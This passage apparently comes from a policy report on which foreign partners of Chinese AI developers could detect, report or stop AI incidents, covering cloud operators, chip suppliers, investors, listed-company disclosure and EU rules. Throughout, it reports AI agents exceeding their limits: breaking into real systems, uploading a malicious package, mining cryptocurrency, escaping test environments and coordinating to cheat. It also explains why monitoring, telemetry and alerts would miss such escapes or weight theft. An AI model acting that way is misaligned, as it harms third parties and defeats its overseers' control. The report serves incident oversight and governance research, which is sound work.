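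Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved but had not identified a victim. A cloud operator between them would have had less evidence than either, since it would have seen one customer's program sending some unusual requests. The agents used accounts on several other online services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI identified these services in its investigation and said it was notifying their owners. Modal confirmed that its platform's isolation had held.

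OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two victims it had reached had noticed nothing.

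Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps to run such evaluations, had supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests. Its position resembled a cloud operator's, and neither it nor Anthropic knew about the open connection. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Nobody had looked for the evidence, which had existed for about three months.

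*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed further escapes on the same day in early August. Later that month an American research firm, Frontier Security, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment that the British institute had designed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*). Frontier Security was not Moonshot's business partner. Outsiders who can run a Chinese model themselves can sometimes find its faults without access to the company that made it, but they can't learn what happened during the company's own training and tests.

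### The firewall alert at Alibaba

The closest Chinese example involves ROME, an agent that a team linked to Alibaba built on one of the company's Qwen models. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report on training the agent, describes the incident. The firewall service that Alibaba Cloud manages for its customers raised severe alerts about the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

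The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured system or an outside break-in. But the alerts kept coming back at irregular intervals, and when the team compared their times with its training records, they matched periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had started the activity itself, although none of its tasks had asked for it or required it. In one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

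The team needed the training records to find out what had set off the firewall alerts. A foreign company in Alibaba Cloud's place would have had only the alerts, and might not have looked into them. A managed firewall sends its alerts to the customer, and *Let It Flow* doesn't mention anyone at Alibaba Cloud investigating them. An employee who did investigate would probably have made the same mistake the team made at first, without the training records that later corrected it.

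The team published the episode itself, to explain why it had added safety examples to the agent's training data. The report first appeared in December 2025. Forbes covered the mining more than two months later, on 11 March 2026, according to the reference list of *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). The episode shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes report a loss of control without outside pressure. But the known harms, wasted computing and some legal and reputational risk, fell mostly on the team itself. A developer whose agent had damaged another company's systems would have much more to lose by publishing.

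| Case | First sign of trouble | Who traced it to an AI agent | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | The developers | The developers |
| Hugging Face break-in | An OpenAI team in May, Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face recognised an agent, and OpenAI recognised its own models | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests | In one case, the automatic removal of a malicious software package | Anthropic | Anthropic |
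| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Frontier Security | Frontier Security |

In Anthropic's case, one of the Claude models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of software for the Python programming language. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. Like Alibaba Cloud's firewall, those systems responded correctly to the suspicious activity but did not show that an AI model was behind it.

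### What an operator can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Besides securing their systems and keeping records, these companies could verify who a customer is, classify the kind of computing work it does and measure how much computing it uses. They could do all of this without reading the customer's data, but how much an operator sees depends on what it sells.

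| What the Chinese company rents | What the operator normally sees | What it normally doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power for its own servers | The contract, electricity use and the volume of traffic on outside connections | Anything inside the servers |
| Servers or virtual machines | Also the number of chips, the hours of use and the network addresses that they contact | Prompts, weights, training data and staff messages |
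| Access to the operator's own AI model | Also prompts and replies, within the limits of the contract | What the customer does with the replies |

Most simply, the operator knows the name on the contract and the account that pays, but the name may belong to a subsidiary or a reseller. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese AI Firms Circumvent US Chip Export Controls via Third Parties*, reports that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies under US export restrictions, got access to restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries and cloud rentals. An operator several steps removed from the real user might not know which company to ask about an incident.

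An operator can easily use the bill to estimate the most computing a customer could have done. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision that developers often use for training. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, it would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, so the actual total would be lower.

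Operators can also make a good guess at the type of work. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Serving a public chatbot produces external traffic that rises and falls with the time of day. But chip use and traffic patterns don't show whether anything went wrong. An agent that spent the month attacking other computers might use the same chips for the same number of hours as one that did its tasks properly.

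Network traffic is more useful. Encryption hides the content, but the operator can still see which addresses its customers' computers contact, when, and how much data they send. If a rented server attacks another company, the traffic comes from one of the operator's addresses, so a victim who traces the attack would normally complain to the operator first. The operator could then work out which customer was using the address at the time. This seems the most likely way for a foreign operator to learn that a Chinese agent had escaped, although an agent that relayed its traffic through other services, as OpenAI's did, would be harder to trace.

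Security alerts are an operator's most useful source of information, but it may not have any, because many customers run their own monitoring or buy a service that sends alerts straight to them. At OpenAI, the agents had got into the company's public cloud environment by 19 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised the alarm.

An operator normally doesn't see a customer's prompts, weights, training data or staff messages, partly for technical reasons and partly because of the contract. Because it controls the physical machine, it could often copy what a customer keeps there, but customers would leave an operator that did so routinely. Some newer chips can also encrypt data while processing it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In ordinary rentals, though, an operator that gets a court order or has reason to suspect a crime can preserve far more than it would normally look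 at.

By contrast, a company that sells access to its own model can read the requests. OpenAI and Google sold AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal at the time, according to the OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, another AI-generated summary. Such a provider could notice a Chinese customer misusing its model, but it would learn of an accident with the customer's own models only if somebody asked its model for help with one.

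### Where Chinese companies run their models

Chinese companies can use domestic clouds, foreign cloud brands inside China, or data centres abroad. ROME trained on Alibaba Cloud, which is domestic, so no foreign operator could have seen the incident.

Amazon and Microsoft offer their clouds in mainland China through Chinese licensees. Sinnet and NWCD run Amazon's service, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's. The licensee signs the contracts and operates the service, so it, rather than the foreign company, would see a customer's identity and traffic. The foreign company supplies the technology, as Framatome did at Taishan, and would probably hear about an incident only if the licensee needed its help to fix something.

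Foreign operators have their best view of an AI incident in offshore training, where a Chinese company trains its models in data centres outside the mainland. Companies do this largely because the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, while Chinese companies could still rent the same chips elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Chinese cloud companies also have their own data centres abroad, where the only foreign operator may be a landlord supplying the building and power.

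Offshore operators have their own reasons to keep quiet. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Such a company would be unlikely to volunteer that one of its Chinese customers had lost control of a model. But China's ban on giving data stored in the mainland to foreign police does not cover logs in Malaysia, so an offshore operator is freer to speak than the engineer in Shanghai.

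No reliable public figure exists for how much Chinese AI work takes place offshore, so nobody can say what share of Chinese AI incidents a foreign operator could notice. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs chip export controls, did not quantify remote use when it announced new rules on it in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

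### US rules on remote customers

The United States tightened its rules on remote access in three steps during 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China, including that the recipient must rigorously check its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. For a data centre in China, the Chinese buyer does this checking.

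On 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. The guidance didn't require genuine data-centre operators to end their existing services.

The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, went further. BIS said its purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips whose use changes after the sale, and adds licence requirements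 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than developers use for the largest training runs. The count can include several data centres if they are networked to work as one.

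To apply the rule, an operator has to know where its customers' parent companies are based and how much computing power it gives those customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* had proposed much the same checks, identity verification and compute accounting, and operators now have a legal reason to make them. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. This would make it easier to find out whose agent had caused a future incident. But the rule covers who gets the chips and how many, so a customer whose model had escaped could still be complying with it.

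The rule may also reduce what foreign operators can see. Data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If BIS refuses, or if the operators prefer to drop these customers, more Chinese training will move to domestic clouds. By restricting China's access to computing, the United States would then also have removed some of the few outsiders who might notice an accident.

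The US House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, ABC News reported. In June, Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This suggests that some American operators aren't sure whether they may report a suspicious customer even to their own government.

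### Which incidents would an operator notice?

If a foreign operator hosted a Chinese company's model on rented servers, what it noticed would depend mostly on whether the incident affected computers outside the customer's own systems.

| Incident | What the operator might notice | Who would know more |
|---|---|---|
| A product harms its users | Nothing unusual | Users, doctors and the developer |
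| A customer misuses the model | Nothing, unless the attack also runs on the operator's computers | The developer and the victims |
| Someone steals the weights | A large transfer or a suspicious login | The developer, if it checks |
| An agent misbehaves inside the developer's own systems | Perhaps unusual use of the chips | The developer |
| An agent attacks other companies' computers | Strange traffic, security alerts and complaints from victims | The developer, if it checks |

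The theft of a model's weights would be easy to overlook. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A thief who spread the copying over 30 days would need only about 3 megabits a second, roughly what one person uses to watch a video. Large clouds carry so much traffic that nobody would notice the copying from its volume alone.

An agent that stays within the developer's systems is even harder to see from outside. For weeks, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and coordinated their attempts to cheat through an internal server. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of these messages. An outside operator would have seen only ordinary traffic between one customer's machines.

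A cloud operator does have some advantages over Framatome, which read the gas levels in Taishan's cooling water. Framatome relied on the plant to share its data, but a cloud operator's billing and network records come from its own equipment, so the customer can't withhold them. The operator can also switch off the computers, whereas Framatome depended on the reactor's owners to shut it down.

But Framatome understood the gas far better than a cloud or data-centre operator could understand its alerts. Gas in the water meant damaged cladding, and Framatome could compare the readings with the regulator's limit.

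A cloud operator has no sign that points specifically to a runaway agent. Cryptocurrency-mining traffic can also come from a hijacked account, a dishonest employee or a customer breaking the terms of service. Suppose a large cloud gets 1,000 alerts about such traffic a year and an AI agent causes one of them. An operator that treats every alert as a hijacked account will be right 999 times and has little reason to investigate the other one differently. No regulator has set a level of suspicious traffic above which a developer must stop training.

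A foreign operator would also have less time to act. The gas at Taishan built up over about eight months before the story broke, which left Framatome time to apply for a permit and argue its case. OpenAI's agents spent three days inside Hugging Face. If an operator took as long as New Zealand's embassy did to decide whom to tell, the incident would be long over by the time it reported it, though its logs could still help establish what had happened.

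The operator would probably start by asking the customer. A Chinese developer could reply that it was running a security test and had misconfigured something, which might be true, and promise to fix it. Few operators would press further, because they have no right to see the training records that could contradict the answer. On 27 June, OpenAI staff who did have access to such records traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue.

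## What would chip suppliers and investors see?

Chip suppliers and investors would see less of an AI incident than a cloud operator, which carries the traffic of an escaped agent. A chip supplier has usually delivered the hardware months earlier, and an investor may never have seen the laboratory. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most large AI developers prefer, would hear of an incident in China only if it damaged the hardware or a customer's engineers mentioned it. A shareholder would depend on what the managers chose to report.

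### What a supplier learns after the sale

After selling a chip, Nvidia hears about it mainly when something breaks. A customer whose training run keeps crashing may send in logs from the driver, the software a computer uses to control the chip. These logs show which chip failed, when, and with what error code. Customers also return faulty boards, but these hold no copy of the customer's model because their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

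Important customers can get much deeper support. In January 2026 Congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote that documents from Nvidia showed its engineers helping the Chinese developer DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently. Engineers in that position could know a training run about as well as Framatome knew the fuel at Taishan. The records also reached Washington, but only because a congressional committee obtained them. The engineers were working on speed, though, and someone who tunes software looks at how long each calculation takes and has little need to read what the model writes.

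Telemetry, the operating data that hardware sends to whoever runs or supplies it, gives a steadier view. Nvidia announced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the service tracks power use, how busy the chips are, memory traffic, the health of the connections between chips, hotspots, software settings and errors. It also uses cryptography to check the integrity of the chips. It covers only machines that the owner has enrolled, as Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* explains. Tom's Hardware reports that customers can inspect the program's code and that Nvidia cannot use it to switch chips off.

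None of these measurements shows what a model's computation is for. When Alibaba's ROME agent apparently mined cryptocurrency, any chips it used would have been busy and hot, as they are in ordinary training. An agent that attacks another company mostly sends short messages over the network, so it might not change the readings.

The most visible sign of an incident might be a training run that stops suddenly, but large runs stop so often that Nvidia would learn nothing from one more stop. Nvidia's H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, so if a developer halted a run on 10,000 of them because its model had escaped, power use could fall by as much as 7 megawatts within seconds. Ordinary faults also stop runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day, and most of them were hardware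 faults.

### Checking where the chips are

The US government is interested in telemetry as a way to find out whether chips have been smuggled to China, and this interest has little to do with accidents. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also appointed a compliance chief who will report to the chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool covered about 100,000 chips, and Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

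One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays only make the chip seem further away than it is. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the data centres across the strait in Johor.

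Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the department choose among several methods, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors came. Rehman says the post is not deeply researched, but the point is sound. Advance notice would also make inspectors less likely to stumble on an incident.

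The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not comment. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence. This would let an outsider stop a customer's computers remotely, which no chip supplier can do now.

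After an incident, location checks would show which country the chips were in, and therefore whose police and courts could ask for the records, but they would not reveal that an incident had happened. A compliance team looking for smuggled chips would also have no reason to look into a legal customer's strange readings.

### Are both governments closing the channel?

Beijing fears the features that would make a chip supplier useful as a source of information. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).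 Beijing has no reason to welcome Fleet Intelligence either, since it sends data about Chinese computing to an American company that faces US government audits. A foreign supplier that located chips inside China might also have to consider the State Council's April 2026 ban on illegally collecting supply-chain information.

Both governments have since made the trade itself smaller.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
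|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, case by case | |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill | Denounces the bills as a threat to supply chains |
| August 2026 | | Admits the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in large offshore data centres that serve Chinese companies | Holds back approval for large-scale H200 imports |
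| December 2026 | The Senate Banking Committee's chairman backs the three bills | |

The January rules excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, Newsday reported. Even H200 shipments were minimal at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when China did let some in, each company had to keep most of its allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

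On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold US$2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

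Ten thousand chips running at their theoretical maximum would still reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. So Nvidia has customers in China that could cause a serious incident, but it has little involvement in their next purchases. If they move to Huawei's chips, their supplier will be Chinese.

Nvidia can't see what happens on smuggled chips either. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, though an export lawyer told the outlet that this may have happened in data centres abroad. A developer with smuggled chips will not enrol them in Nvidia's monitoring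 service or send Nvidia crash logs, and it would have both the chips and any accident on them to hide.

The three bills would go further. Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add them to the defence bill and needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted chip-making machines in China. That would put ASML in a similar position to Framatome at Taishan. But any fault ASML described to Washington would be in a chip factory, and the bill would not require suppliers to report on AI models.

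By contrast, suppliers are learning more about data centres outside China. The November rule on remote access gives exporters good reason to ask who a data centre's customers are, although Morrison Foerster notes that many US-owned operators are exempt from its new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries. Nvidia will therefore learn more about data centres abroad just as their operators have a reason to drop Chinese customers. Beijing kept most of the H200s outside the mainland, and Washington is making it harder to use them there.

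### What a director can find out

Fonterra held three of Sanlu's seven board seats, yet it learned of the melamine about two months after Sanlu's own tests. Few foreign investors in Chinese AI companies have that much influence. A venture investor usually gets regular accounts, the right to inspect the books and perhaps a seat on the board or permission to attend its meetings. It can often veto a sale of the company or a new issue of shares, but it has no say over whether to halt a training run.

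Boards also meet too rarely to catch a fast incident. If a board meets four times a year, the next meeting would be about six weeks away on average when an incident happens. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for three days. Managers could call a special meeting, as EDF asked the Taishan venture to do, but they would do so only if they wanted the directors to know or already had to tell them.

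American law now discourages the investments that would give Americans the most information about Chinese AI developers. Since 2 January 2025 a Treasury Department rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or AI intended for military or mass-surveillance use. They must notify the Treasury about some deals below that level. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, unless the investor also gets rights beyond those of an ordinary minority shareholder. An American fund may therefore buy shares in a listed Chinese developer, but not with a board seat, which would let it question managers. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

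China also limits foreign investment. It has long capped foreign ownership in many internet services, so foreign investors often buy shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls the mainland business through contracts. A director of the Cayman company may have little contact with the engineers. Since 2021 China has also reviewed foreign investments in important information technology for national security. In April 2026 it used this power to prohibit Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Bloomberg reported the same month that officials had told several AI start-ups to refuse American money unless the government approved it.

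Neither government has forced out everyone who invested earlier. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, has said that global institutional investors own about 60% of it. In 2024 its five-member board included people from the American investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic. This is the nearest equivalent to Fonterra's position among the large AI developers, although the founder's shares carry extra votes. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director would be closer to an accident at ByteDance than the American firms' board members.

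Investors from countries that have imposed no ban have also bought stakes. Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in the developer Zhipu in 2024, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in Zhipu's rival MiniMax when it listed. Prosus, a Dutch company, owned nearly a quarter of Tencent in 2025 and had two associates on its board. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, funded DeepSeek in its early years, so DeepSeek had no foreign shareholder at that time to tell about an incident.

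### Companies listed in Hong Kong

A listed company must publicly disclose information that it would otherwise share only with its directors. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed on 9 January. Companies already listed there include SenseTime, which develops image recognition, and internet groups such as Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which also develop large models.

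Since 2013 Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance has required a listed company to publish inside information "as soon as reasonably practicable". If one of these developers lost control of an agent, the duty would start when a director or manager knew about it, or reasonably ought to have known. It wouldn't start if only an engineer knew and hadn't reported it. The information must also be specific, unknown to the market and likely to have a material effect on the share price. A tribunal can fine the company and its directors up to HK$8 million each, about US$1 million.

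The test concerns the share price, so the same incident can be inside information at a small company and trivial at a large one. Suppose an escaped agent costs its developer 100 million yuan. That is nearly a third of Zhipu's 2024 revenue, so Zhipu would almost certainly have to announce it. Tencent took in about 100 million yuan every 80 minutes that year. A near miss that cost nothing and harmed nobody might not affect either company's share price, even if safety researchers would consider it alarming.

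The prospectuses show the same emphasis. MiniMax disclosed a copyright suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, and Zhipu disclosed that the United States had put it, like CGN, on the Entity List. Both could cost investors money. On safety, a company can meet its obligations with general warnings, such as that its models might produce harmful content or that hackers might breach its systems. These warnings are accurate whether or not an incident has happened, so investors can't use them to detect one.

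The milk scandal suggests that a listing makes a difference once officials have exposed a problem. Mengniu, a Hong Kong-listed dairy company whose formula contained melamine, suspended trading in September 2008 after officials named it in their test results. Its shares lost about 60% of their value on the day trading resumed. The disclosure law did not exist yet, but the fall shows why investors need such information and why managers would like to delay releasing it.

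Mainland confidentiality rules limit what a company may publish. Since March 2023, Chinese companies listing abroad, including in Hong Kong, have needed official approval before giving state secrets or the "work secrets" of government bodies to banks, auditors or foreign regulators. They must also follow special procedures for other documents whose leak could harm national security. An incident involving a military customer or a power grid could easily fall under these rules. A conflict with mainland law does not automatically excuse a company in Hong Kong from disclosure. It has to ask the city's securities regulator for a waiver, so the regulator would at least learn that the company was withholding information.

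A listing would help most once a rumour had started. If the press reported an accident, or the share price moved oddly, the stock exchange could ask the company to explain. The company would then have to publish what it knew or state that it had no inside information, and Hong Kong law punishes false statements to the market. A listed developer's lawyers would therefore have to check the wording of a press release like Framatome's mild reply to CNN about a "performance issue" carefully.

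### Companies that build Chinese models into their products

Foreign carmakers and phone makers use Chinese models because AI assistants in products sold in China must comply with Chinese rules. In March 2025 BMW announced that it would put Alibaba's Qwen into cars for the Chinese market, and Mercedes-Benz has worked with ByteDance. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company for AI features on iPhones in China. Some companies also use Chinese models outside China. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

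These companies would notice harm to users sooner than anyone except the users themselves. If a carmaker has 500,000 cars whose drivers each make ten requests a day, and the cars' AI assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, the carmaker would have about five cases a day, while a single driver would wait more than 270 years on average to get one. A foreign company would hold the complaints, whereas in 2008 Sanlu held them.

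However, the foreign carmaker would see only what its own contract and software record. If the Chinese developer runs the model on its servers, the carmaker may have to ask the developer for the details. If the carmaker instead runs a downloaded copy, as anyone can with the open versions of Qwen, it has the full records and can keep them outside China, where it is free to publish them. It can also test the model as thoroughly as Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.

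Nobody in this position can see inside the laboratory. A model that broke out during a test in Hangzhou might never go on sale, or might reach customers only after the developer had corrected the fault. A carmaker might notice only a delayed release or an unexplained update. China's commerce ministry has also been considering export controls on advanced models and training data, and has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies*. Such controls could give a developer a legal reason not to tell a foreign customer how a failure had happened.

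Commercial users also face pressures that Fonterra did not. If the faulty assistant is in cars or phones sold in Europe or America, the injured people and their regulators are in the company's home market, as they were when Baxter recalled its heparin. For cars sold only in China, a carmaker would have the same reasons as other foreign partners to settle the matter privately with its supplier. It can remove the model from its own cars, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

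### The partners compared

A growing number of partners mostly see an incident after it has reached the public or the market, while those with private information about the developer or its computers have a shrinking role.

| Foreign partner | What it sees | How soon | Power to force a stop | Role in Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore data-centre operator | The customer's name, its use of chips, outside traffic and victims' complaints | Hours or days, if it investigates | Can switch off the computers it runs | Shrinking, as US licences become necessary |
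| Chip supplier | Hardware faults, and telemetry where the owner shares it | Quickly for a broken chip, perhaps never for a model's behaviour | None over chips already sold, though it can withhold support | Shrinking, under pressure from both governments |
| Private investor with a board seat | What managers tell the board | Often weeks | Can argue and vote, but seldom has a majority | Shrinking, especially for Americans |
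| Shareholder in a listed developer | Public announcements | At the same time as everyone else | Can only sell its shares | Growing since the listings of January 2026 |
| Company that builds a Chinese model into its products | Failures in its own products | Days or weeks after customers start to complain | Can remove the model from its own products | Growing |

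## Who would receive a partner's warning, and would it be believed?

A foreign partner with evidence of an AI incident in China would need to tell someone who had reason to believe it. Governments decided long ago who should hear first about nuclear accidents and contaminated food, but by late 2026 they had only begun to do so for AI.

### Nuclear accidents and contaminated food

In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl explosion until instruments in Sweden picked up the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which China joined in 1987. It requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency, and any countries at risk, if radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety.

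Taishan 1 fell below this threshold, since by EDF's account the plant released the gas only within authorised limits. The nearest foreign country, Vietnam, is about 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is much closer, but the convention does not treat it as another country because it is part of China. China could have reported the damaged fuel voluntarily but had no duty to. Framatome could not have given notice under the convention, because only governments can.

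For food, governments alert each other to contamination through the International Food Safety Authorities Network, which the World Health Organization (WHO) runs. The Chinese authorities told the network about Sanlu no earlier than 9 September 2008, because their account mentions the city's report to the province on that date. By then Fonterra's directors had known about the melamine for 38 days. The network could not help much while the city was keeping the news from higher levels of government.

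WHO also has a stronger tool in the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, which allow it to act on reports from sources other than the government concerned. It asks that government to verify the reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. A foreign company could write to WHO about sick babies, and WHO could ask Beijing to verify the report.

No international body can receive a partner's warning about an AI incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it draws on news reports. One entry, *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), covers talks rather than an incident. A partner's private knowledge would appear in the monitor only after the press had reported it.

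### The authorised representative in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires one kind of foreign partner to report its client. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose AI model there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must stop representing the developer and immediately tell the AI Office why.

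An authorised representative that stops working for a company it has lost confidence in has to give its reasons to a regulator. Fonterra and Framatome had no such duty, and a supplier that loses confidence in a customer can usually let the contract lapse without explanation.

The article exempts developers of free, open-source models if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public, unless the model poses systemic risks. Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so their developers may not need a representative. The exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risks.

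A representative would also have trouble discovering an accident. It sees documents the developer has prepared, so it would learn about an escaped agent in Hangzhou only if someone had recorded the escape. If the representative were the developer's own European subsidiary, it would have to report its parent company. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an accident during training.

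Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risks to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity, and requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies that sign must also give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. This would help a carmaker that had built a Chinese model into its products, but the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

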